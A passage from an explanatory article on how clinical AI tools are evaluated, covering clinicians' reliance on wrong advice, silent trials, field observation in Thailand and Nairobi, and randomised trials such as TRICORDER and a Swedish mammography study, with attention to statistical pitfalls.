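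Telling staff to be sceptical may not be enough either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* mostly followed an AI's wrong classification of patients whether or not they thought the AI was reliable. Reliance varies between groups, though. The pilot paper cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

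Experiments like these cannot show whether staff have enough authority to overrule the software, because participants are always free to submit their own answer. In a clinic, a nurse may have to persuade a doctor or explain in writing why the software was wrong.

### The limits of written cases

Written cases let researchers show the same error to hundreds of people, but they leave out much of a clinician's work. *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten dental specialists judged pictures of mouth lesions. The participants objected that they would normally consider whether the patient smoked or wore braces. They also said they would consult an AI mainly about difficult cases, whereas the experiment gave them one case after another. Judging cases in quick succession may encourage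 people to rely on the AI.

Most experiments also lack the time pressure and interruptions of a clinic, so participants may check the advice more carefully than they would at work. But they may also take less care, because a wrong answer has no consequences for a patient. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

Disease is usually far more common in these studies than in practice. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane and colleagues' study showed cancer, whereas about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have it, according to the Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Wolfe notes that people miss more targets when targets are rare. A radiologist who finds cancer in every second mammogram is likely to search harder than one who might read 250 before seeing a case.

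AI errors are often too common as well:

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers posing as an AI | 30% of the last 40 suggestions |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial mammography AI | 47% |
| Trial in Pakistan | GPT-4o with planted errors | 50% of cases, in one group |
| Lung pathology trial | A model for reading tissue slides | 2% |

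Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but readers may stop trusting a tool that is wrong half the time. Readers have much less reason to check a tool that is wrong once in 50 cases, so they might follow a larger share of its errors, even though the total harm is smaller.

Experiments that use finished images also don't test how AI advice affects the person taking the images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI advice while they were scanning a patient. A sonographer decides where to point the probe and when to stop. If the AI wrongly indicates that everything is normal, the sonographer may stop before recording the image that would have revealed the mistake, so no one reviewing the scan later could find it.

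## Silent trials and observation in working clinics

Written cases don't reproduce the missing data, slow connections and interruptions of a working clinic. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, runs the tool on the clinic's live data and connections but hides its results from the people giving care, so its mistakes don't affect patients. Researchers log the results and later compare them with what happened to the patients.

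### What a silent trial can measure

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends freezing the model before a silent trial. It also recommends using the trial to measure missing data, delay, the number of alerts, and drift, which is a change over time in the data or the model's performance.

Live data can differ from archived data even if both come from the same hospital. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 9:00 and the result reaches the patient's record at 10:30. The archive may list the result under 9:00, so a model tested on archived data could use it to make a prediction for 9:30. A model running live at 9:30 would not have the result yet.

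A silent trial cannot measure any effect on people, because nobody sees the tool's alerts. Researchers can count the alerts, but they can't tell how many of them staff would ignore, or how often one would interrupt a nurse, correct a diagnosis or lead a doctor to abandon a right answer.

Ordinary care also makes the results harder to score. If a doctor notices that a child is getting worse and treats the child in time to prevent an emergency, researchers will count the tool's hidden alert as false, even though the danger was real.

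### Ninety days in a children's intensive care unit

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. P-WIN estimates the risk that a patient will need resuscitation, a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube. It collected up to 550 pieces of information per patient from the hospital's records every 30 minutes. When a request for data failed, it used the last values it had received, if any.

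The trial ran from January 7 to April 7, 2026, and covered 1,005 patients. Of these, 62 had a total of 99 emergencies that counted towards the results. The researchers used a threshold they had chosen using records from 2021 and 2022.

| Measure | Stored records | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies with an alert 1 to 24 hours before | 80% | 73% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.20 | 0.21 |
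| Admissions with alerts in which one correctly preceded the first emergency | 11% | 12% |

P-WIN performed nearly as well on live data as on stored data. The 95% confidence interval for the 73% sensitivity runs from 64% to 81%, so the fall could be due to chance.

The 73% figure includes every emergency, and some children had more than one. P-WIN gave an alert between 1 and 24 hours before the first emergency in only 36 of 62 admissions (58%). A warning would probably help most before the first emergency, because afterwards staff already know the child is in danger. The emergencies P-WIN missed also tended to happen earlier in the stay. Half of them happened within about 25 hours of admission, while the median for those it detected was 151 hours.

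Only 4% of individual alerts correctly preceded an emergency. If the unit's roughly 100 beds were full and every patient had the average number of alerts, staff would receive about 21 a day, and fewer than one would be correct. The true total could be higher, because the average gives short and long stays equal weight.

The hospital already had two ways to identify children at risk. Its rule-based warning tool detected 39% of the emergencies, and the lists staff drew up at twice-daily meetings included 23%. However, 10% of the staff's warnings were correct, more than double P-WIN's share. The comparison is also a little unfair to staff, because they considered only the next 12-hour shift and included some risks that P-WIN does not predict.

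A smaller version of P-WIN, with 12 inputs instead of 550, detected 69% of the emergencies and raised alerts at the same rate. A hospital might lose little by choosing a model with far fewer data feeds to maintain. The trial cannot show whether either version would help the children. P-WIN's earliest alert typically came 15 hours before the emergency, but staff might not know what to do with a warning that early, especially if the child looked well.

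### Failures that appear on live data

Other tools have lost much more of their performance in silent trials. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether there is an obstruction in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses language models to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

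| Tool | Measure | Stored data | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney obstruction | AUC | 0.90 | 0.50, then 0.85 to 0.91 after corrections |
| Immunotherapy side effects | F1 | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.79 |

The kidney model initially did no better than chance. The investigators found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had all changed since they built the model. After they corrected these problems, the model performed well in silent tests on two independent sets of patients.

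Gallifant and colleagues attribute their system's lower score to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the 0.92 covers only whether the system detected a current side effect, while the silent-trial scores also cover its severity, its cause and how certain the doctor was.

Seventeen research staff then used the system in a randomised crossover. The median time to review a note fell from 7.1 to 4.0 minutes. Staff agreement on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the accuracy of their severity grades did not clearly improve. People who see the same suggestion can agree because they all accept it, including when it is wrong. The silent trial could not have shown this because it had no users.

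### Estimating workload without following patients

Silent trials need to last long enough for researchers to learn which patients were ill. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month silent trial in Greater Manchester, in which an AI tool analysed 13,802 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The tool can identify 124 kinds of abnormality, and the researchers wanted to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the radiologists' queue.

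The researchers assumed that 1% of these patients had a cancer visible on the X-ray, rather than following them to see who had cancer. They estimated sensitivity from older X-rays of 1,282 people with confirmed lung cancer.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | X-rays given priority | Sensitivity | Estimated positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 10.8% | 90.8% | 8.4% |
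| 32 chosen with clinicians' advice | 21.6% | 95.9% | 4.4% |
| All 41 candidates | 37.9% | 97.3% | 2.6% |

The share of X-rays given priority is a direct measurement, and the most useful result for a radiology department planning its work. Basing priority on 32 abnormalities instead of 18 would prioritise about seven more people with cancer among the 13,802, and about 1,490 more without it.

The other columns are less certain. All the older X-rays came from patients whose original report described an abnormality that needed follow-up, so the sensitivity figures leave out cancers that the reporting radiologist missed. The positive predictive value depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of patients had a visible cancer. With the clinicians' selection, it would be about 2.2% if 0.5% of patients had one and 8.9% if 2% did.

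*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that researchers run these trials in very different ways and choose different measures of success, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, also concludes that the method is not yet standardised. Readers therefore need to check what each silent trial involved.

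### Three studies of eye screening in Thailand

Researchers can find problems that do not appear in a log by watching staff at work, asking them why they did something and following what happens when the tool fails. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy is a good example of what observation adds, because researchers also studied it on stored images and in a live cohort.

In 2019, the developers and Thai eye specialists reported a test on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The model detected 97% of disease needing referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. All the photographs were gradable, so the test could not show how often the system would reject a photograph taken in a clinic.

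*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations and interviews with nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses often had to take photographs in poor light, and slow uploads kept patients waiting. When the system could not grade an image, it recommended referral to a specialist, which patients and nurses did not always want.

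To illustrate how much ungradable images can matter, suppose 1,000 people attend screening, 10% have the disease, and the system has 95% sensitivity and specificity on images it can grade. The clinic refers everyone with a positive result or an ungradable image.

| | No ungradable images | 20% of patients have ungradable images |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 140 | 312 |
| Referred people who have the disease | 95 | 96 |
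| Share of referrals with the disease | 68% | 31% |

Referrals more than double, but the clinic finds only one more person with the disease. The model's accuracy on gradable images is the same in both columns.

Lowering the image-quality standard would reduce these referrals, but the model might then misread some of the poorer images. Better lighting avoids that risk. Beede and colleagues could identify such causes because they saw the rooms and spoke to the nurses, while a log would have recorded only that an image was ungradable. Their observations can't reliably predict failure rates at other clinics, and nurses may work differently while being watched.

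The live cohort ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, screened 7,940 patients for inclusion at nine primary-care sites and analysed 7,651. Patients received a result and a referral recommendation during the visit. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every image. The researchers scored both the system and these specialists against the agreed judgement of other retina specialists.

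| Vision-threatening retinopathy | System | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system would find about seven more cases than the regional specialists for every 100 people with vision-threatening disease, without raising more false alarms. This is much stronger evidence that the model works with ordinary clinic photographs than the stored-image test provided.

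The clinics referred 31.5% of patients. Some had retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina, while others had ungradable images or poor eyesight. Eye departments need to plan for all of these referrals, including those that do not result from the model's diagnosis. The cohort excluded people if staff could not photograph either eye, so even this live study left out some of the patients who are hardest to screen.

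All the patients in the cohort used the system, so the study cannot show whether the system saved more people's sight than the existing programme would have. Showing this would require a comparison group and enough follow-up to find out whether referred patients received treatment.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Getting clinicians to act on a tool's advice can take a lot of work, as AI Consult shows. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its online health records. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. When an officer finishes a section of a patient's notes, the software sends the notes to a language model, GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a window that the officer must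 acknowledge.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier versions of the tool. Clinicians used the first in only about 60% of visits, partly because they had to ask for advice. Penda then tried checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. An early design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

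Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians from January to April 2025, choosing them at random within each clinic. In the first month, Penda staff shadowed clinicians and found that the tool often responded too late to be useful. The delay had not appeared in earlier testing because fewer people were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, but in a later survey some clinicians still asked for it to be faster.

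Prompt answers alone did not at first lower the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which was similar in both groups, at 35% to 40%. The tool ran silently in the comparison group, so researchers could measure the share there too. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

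Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Error rates were roughly 29% with the tool and 35% without it for diagnosis, and 49% and 57% for treatment. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. The coaching probably helped, but the faster software and more reliable alerts may explain part of the improvement.

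The reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may reflect fuller records. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, a clinician seeing 25 patients a day would need about 85 more minutes. Patients with the most alerts accounted for much of the difference, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to alerts.

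Penda's safety reports include two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The tool, running silently, had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen also died. In that case the clinician had access to the tool, which recommended oxygen, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts. Alerts did not appear reliably in the first month. Following the advice might have prevented either death. Researchers planning a silent trial therefore need to decide in advance whether someone will monitor the hidden results and when that person should warn the clinic.

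### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes and fewer recorded errors would make patients healthier. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

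Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and only 90 with it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

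The tool did improve the notes, and experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Penda added no new incentives to use the tool during the trial, which may have limited the tool's effect. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the earlier study.

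The outcome may also have missed some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a baby with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. A child sent home with such a defect might seem no worse after 14 days. One case cannot show that the tool improves care overall, but longer follow-up would help establish how common such cases are.

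Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations by Sam Waton and Jishnu Das that Agweyu and colleagues cite. A connected tool can also interfere with an experiment. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits.

### A brain-bleed detector in routine use

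Researchers can also survey people who have used a tool for some time. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for an American network. The tool, CINA, marks possible bleeding on brain scans.

| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alerts are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
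| The tool has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| Time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the tool when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I look less thoroughly after a negative result | 6.2% |

Seven radiologists complained in their comments that results came late or were unavailable when needed. A result that arrives after the radiologist has signed the report can no longer help with the reading, and several respondents worried that a late or conflicting result could be used against them in court.

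CINA can prevent a missed bleed only if the radiologist reconsiders after a disagreement. Thirty-five percent of respondents thought the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, although the answers about trust, taken literally, suggest that it can do little to correct a radiologist. These respondents may take a second look even if they don't trust a conflicting alert.

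People are not always good judges of how a tool affects them. Few of the surveyed radiologists thought they looked less carefully after a negative result, but in Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers' sensitivity fell sharply on the cancers that the AI had missed. The survey is better evidence about irritation, delays and whether radiologists want to keep the tool (29% would recommend it).

### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

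Many of the most useful findings in Thailand and Kenya concern details that researchers could easily have left out, such as the lighting or the missing green tick. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI tool in live care. More than 150 experts from 18 countries helped to develop it, and it came out in May 2022. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce the full checklist, which includes the following:

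| Topic | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | Who they were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and how much they used the tool |
| Workflow | When staff used the tool, who made the final decision and how the work changed |
| Agreement | How often users departed from the tool's advice, and why |
| Errors | How often the model, equipment or users failed, the apparent causes and the effects on care |
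| Safety | How the researchers looked for harm, and any risks or injuries they found |
| Usability | The results of a recognised evaluation, and how users improved with practice |
| Changes | Any modifications during the study, with their dates and effects |

If a tool did not improve care, the model may have been wrong, or staff may not have used it. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) mentions that only a quarter of intensive-care doctors said they regularly used a tool for deciding when to take patients off a ventilator. Without that figure, a reader might blame the model for any lack of benefit.

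Gupta and colleagues found six studies of AI tools for respiratory failure that compared clinical or practical outcomes with those of a control group. The studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. Only one described the users, and two covered usability. None reported whether any model, equipment or user errors had occurred. The researchers may not have looked for errors, so the lack of reports does not show that none occurred.

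At least three of the six studies appeared before DECIDE-AI existed, so the low score partly reflects reporting habits that predate the guideline. The 19 studies in the glaucoma review covered 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, which the reviewers divided into 28 parts. As a rough comparison over time, the ten papers published up to May 2022 covered an average of 8.5 parts, and the nine later papers covered 8.4. None of the 19 cited DECIDE-AI.

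Some of the later papers must have been under way before the guideline came out, so it may have had too little time to influence them. The reviewers also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if the patients had given informed consent, but consent does not guarantee that a clinician used the tool. A study without users would have no user errors to report, but it would provide no evidence about how the tool works in a clinic.

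## Randomised trials

A tool can work well in a clinic without improving anything for patients. To find out whether it helps them, researchers need a second group of patients who get the same care without the tool. Comparing clinics that chose the tool with clinics that did not can mislead, because keen and well-staffed clinics tend to adopt new tools first. Comparing individual patients can mislead too, because doctors use new tools on people they are worried about. If researchers assign the tool at random, any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, including differences that nobody recorded.

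### Randomising practices instead of patients

Randomising patients is difficult for a tool such as a stethoscope, because a doctor would have to put it down for about half of them and might still apply what they had learned from it. Randomising clinicians is easier, but in the Nairobi trial a configuration error still gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. A cluster trial randomises whole practices, so everyone in a practice is in the same group.

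The disadvantage is that patients at one practice resemble each other. They live in the same area and see the same doctors, so each extra patient adds less information than a stranger would. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if patients at one practice are no more alike than patients at different ones. The number of patients a trial needs rises by this factor:

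design effect = 1 + (patients per practice − 1) × intracluster correlation

With 60 patients per practice and a within-practice correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.59, so 6,000 patients provide as much information as about 3,770 randomised individually. If the 6,000 came from only ten practices, they would be equivalent to about 860. Adding practices therefore helps much more than adding patients to existing ones.

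Some practices will stop using the tool, and they are probably not typical. They may be short of staff, and may have been diagnosing fewer people before the trial began. Excluding them would mean comparing the stronger practices in one group with all the practices in the other. An intention-to-treat analysis prevents this by keeping every practice in its randomly assigned group, whether or not it used the tool. It measures the effect of supplying the tool, and a health service usually has to decide whether to supply it.

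### The AI stethoscope before its trial

The Eko DUO works as an ordinary stethoscope but also has two electrodes. A doctor holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records heart sounds and electrical activity. The recording goes by Bluetooth to the doctor's phone and then to the cloud, where three algorithms each return a yes or a no for one condition. The conditions are atrial fibrillation, heart valve disease and low ejection fraction, a common form of heart failure in which the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat.

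In *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) tested the third algorithm on 1,050 people who had come for a heart ultrasound in London. At the best position on the chest, 93% of recordings were good enough to analyse on the first attempt. Sensitivity was 84.8% and specificity 69.5%. One in ten of these patients had a low ejection fraction, so the positive predictive value was about 24%. If only 2% had a low ejection fraction, it would be about 5%.

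*Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez, 2026) cites an American study of 2,960 adults with an AUC of 0.85, the same as in London. It adds that 98% of the people the device cleared did not have a low ejection fraction. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the London figures give nearly the same percentage, and 90% of all the London patients did not have a low ejection fraction.

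Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a study of 357 patients in which an AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3% for audible valve disease, against 46.2% for a traditional one. Only 13 patients had audible disease, so the AI stethoscope detected 12 cases and the traditional one detected six. Trained study coordinators used the AI device, and several of the researchers were current or former employees of its maker.

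### TRICORDER

None of these studies could show whether family doctors would use the stethoscope, or whether they would diagnose more people if they had it. To find out, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 British practices in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. The 96 practices given stethoscopes had 701,933 registered patients, and the 109 that carried on as usual had 851,242.

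Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) had set out the plan in a protocol with the same main title. Each practice in the AI group got one training session. Clinicians installed the app on their own phones and could use the device on any patient they chose. Practices with poor Wi-Fi or mobile reception in their consulting rooms could not take part, so the trial provides little evidence about places where a cloud tool is most likely to fail.

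The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records. The algorithm looks for only one type of heart failure, but the outcome included every type because doctors record the types inconsistently. If the type it looks for accounts for about half of cases, doubling its detection would raise total diagnoses by only 50%.

Over 12 months, 972 clinicians used the device for 12,725 examinations. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the AI group was 0.94 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which is compatible with anything from 14% fewer diagnoses to 2% more. The device did not shift diagnosis from hospitals to the community, and Hinze reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

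Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the people the AI stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it when doctors followed up with a blood test or scan. The researchers advise using the device only for patients with symptoms, not for routine checks.

Use also fell over the year. Digital Health reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months. In *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, Pillay reports that nearly 40% had stopped altogether and that five practices made 34% of all recordings. Clinicians had to type the results into the patient's record by hand and sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. They ranked a link to the electronic record above payment as an incentive to use the device more.

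The researchers planned to retrain staff, move the stethoscopes to other practices or connect them to the record system if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month at the six-month check. Over the whole year, the average was about 11 examinations a month, above that threshold. But the average was a poor way to detect low use because one practice made nearly a fifth of the recordings. A minimum share of practices still using the device would have been a more informative threshold.

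### Reach

The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the 701,933 registered patients, and fewer if doctors examined anyone twice. The press report *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* (Galvin, 2025) obscured this by describing all 1.5 million patients in the trial as having symptoms of heart failure, when 1.5 million was the total number of adults on the practices' lists.

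Low reach dilutes an effect. If the device changes diagnosis only in the people examined, then:

change in total diagnoses = share of expected cases among examined patients × (detection ratio in those patients − 1)

Suppose the device multiplies detection by 2.33 in the 1.8% of people examined, and their risk of heart failure is the same as everyone else's. Total diagnoses would then rise by 1.8% × 1.33, or 2.4%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

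Falling use was only part of the problem, because even the planned level of use would have had little effect on the total. The protocol assumed at least 60 examinations per practice per year, and doctors made more than twice that many. Kelshiker and colleagues measured the outcome in every registered adult, including healthy young people whom no doctor had reason to examine.

### Higher detection among examined patients

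A second analysis compared patients who had an AI examination with similar patients at the other practices. Detection was 2.33 times as high for heart failure, 3.45 times as high for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as high for valve disease. Eko Health (2026), the maker, led its announcement with these ratios, as had press reports from a conference the previous August.

In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the researchers randomised which practices got stethoscopes, but doctors chose which patients to examine with them. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records. Lumley concludes that the difference could reflect a real benefit but is no longer randomised evidence.

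Matching patients on age and medical history helps, but records leave out much of what a doctor notices. Suppose the device does not help doctors detect heart failure. Among 100 patients with identical records, 20 are breathless today, and 10% of those have heart failure, compared with 1% of the other 80. If doctors use the device only on the breathless patients, they will diagnose heart failure in 10% of them. The matched patients elsewhere include both groups, so doctors will diagnose it in 2.8% of them, and the device will appear to multiply detection by 3.6.

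The randomised result gives a rough check on the 2.33 figure. Doctors were meant to use the device mainly on people with symptoms, whose risk is well above average, so those people should have accounted for more than 1.8% of the expected cases.

| Examined patients' risk, compared with the average | Share of expected cases | Rise in all diagnoses if the device multiplied detection by 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
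| The same | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Three times | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Five times | 9.1% | 12.1% |

These rises assume a full year of follow-up after each examination, and would be about half as large if doctors spread the examinations evenly over the year. Even then, the rises in the last two rows exceed 2%, the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval. Much of the 2.33 ratio therefore probably reflects which patients the doctors examined. A smaller benefit remains possible, because the ratio's 95% confidence interval starts at 1.28, and a ratio of 1.28 in patients at three times the average risk would raise the total by only 1.5%.

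### Two ratios from the same trial

In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports 1,342 new heart failure cases in the AI group and 1,984 in the other group. Dividing by the number of registered patients gives rates of 1.91 and 2.33 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.82. Taken at face value, these figures mean the stethoscope reduced diagnoses by 18%.

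The published ratio of 0.94 comes from a statistical model. The protocol planned one with the practice as a "random effect", which means that each practice can have its own underlying rate of diagnosis. A large practice then has less influence than its number of patients would give it. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Comparison practice | Patients | Cases | Cases per 1,000 |
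|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 10 | 2.0 |
| B | 5,000 | 10 | 2.0 |
| C | 20,000 | 60 | 3.0 |

Pooling the patients gives 2.67 cases per 1,000, while averaging the three practices' rates gives 2.33. If every practice with the AI had a rate of 2.2 per 1,000, the ratio would be 0.82 by the first method and 0.94 by the second. Statistical models used in real trials usually give a ratio between the two.

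The model also counted cases per year of follow-up instead of per registered patient, and it may have adjusted for differences between the groups. Adjusting for age is unlikely to explain the change, because patients in the AI group were a year older on average and the adjustment would probably have lowered the ratio. Dividing press-release totals leaves out these steps, so it is a poor way to analyse a cluster trial, but the case counts alone are not enough to work out how much each step contributed.

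### EAGLE

The closest comparison is EAGLE, an American cluster trial that used a related algorithm on the standard 12-lead heart recording. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that, among 22,641 patients of 120 primary-care teams, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% with the AI and 1.6% without it (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). The number of heart ultrasounds was similar in both groups, so doctors with the AI seem to have chosen better whom to scan.

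Nobody had to remember to use this tool, because it ran automatically. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* explains that the software analysed every patient's recording in both groups but showed the result only to doctors in the AI group. A positive result appeared in the patient's record and triggered an email suggesting an ultrasound. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, doctors who neither ordered an ultrasound nor gave a reason for not ordering one got a reminder. Several groups of physicians had helped to design the report in repeated rounds (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019, *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*).

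EAGLE's denominator included only patients who had a heart recording, while TRICORDER's included every adult on a practice's list, so the same benefit per patient would look much larger in EAGLE.

### The stethoscope in Nigerian maternity care

A version of the Eko stethoscope did raise detection of weak hearts in women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,232 such women at six Nigerian hospitals. Heart failure is easy to miss in such women because pregnancy itself can cause breathlessness and swelling. The researchers found a weak heart, with an ejection fraction below 50%, in 24 of 587 women in the AI group and 12 of 608 in the usual-care group (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27).

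Study staff examined every woman in the AI group with the stethoscope, and all of these women also had a heart ultrasound. Women in the other group had an ultrasound only if their doctor ordered one. The guaranteed ultrasound gave the AI group an advantage, even though the researchers counted a case in that group only if the AI had flagged it. At the start of the study, the scans showed a weak heart in 23 women with usable stethoscope recordings. Flagging women by coin toss would have identified about 12 of them, roughly as many as usual care did.

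The AI did far better than chance, flagging 22 of the 23 women with abnormal hearts. It also flagged 100 women with normal hearts, so only 18% of its alerts were correct. Outside a trial, all 122 women would need a scan, and some would have to pay for it. A fairer test would compare the AI with midwives using a list of symptoms, and offer the same scans to the women the midwives picked out.

Twelve women died in the AI group and three in the other group. The stethoscope is an unlikely cause, and most of the extra deaths were from infections, kidney failure or unknown causes. Nigeria has no national death register, and Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that families in the AI group were more willing to report a death because they had more contact with the study team. The figures partly support this explanation, as hospital records accounted for four deaths in the AI group and two in the other,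 while phone calls to patients and relatives accounted for eight and one. The trial still provides no evidence that finding these weak hearts saved lives.

### Mammography in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomised almost 106,000 women attending routine screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. About 90% of the mammograms in this group had only one reader.

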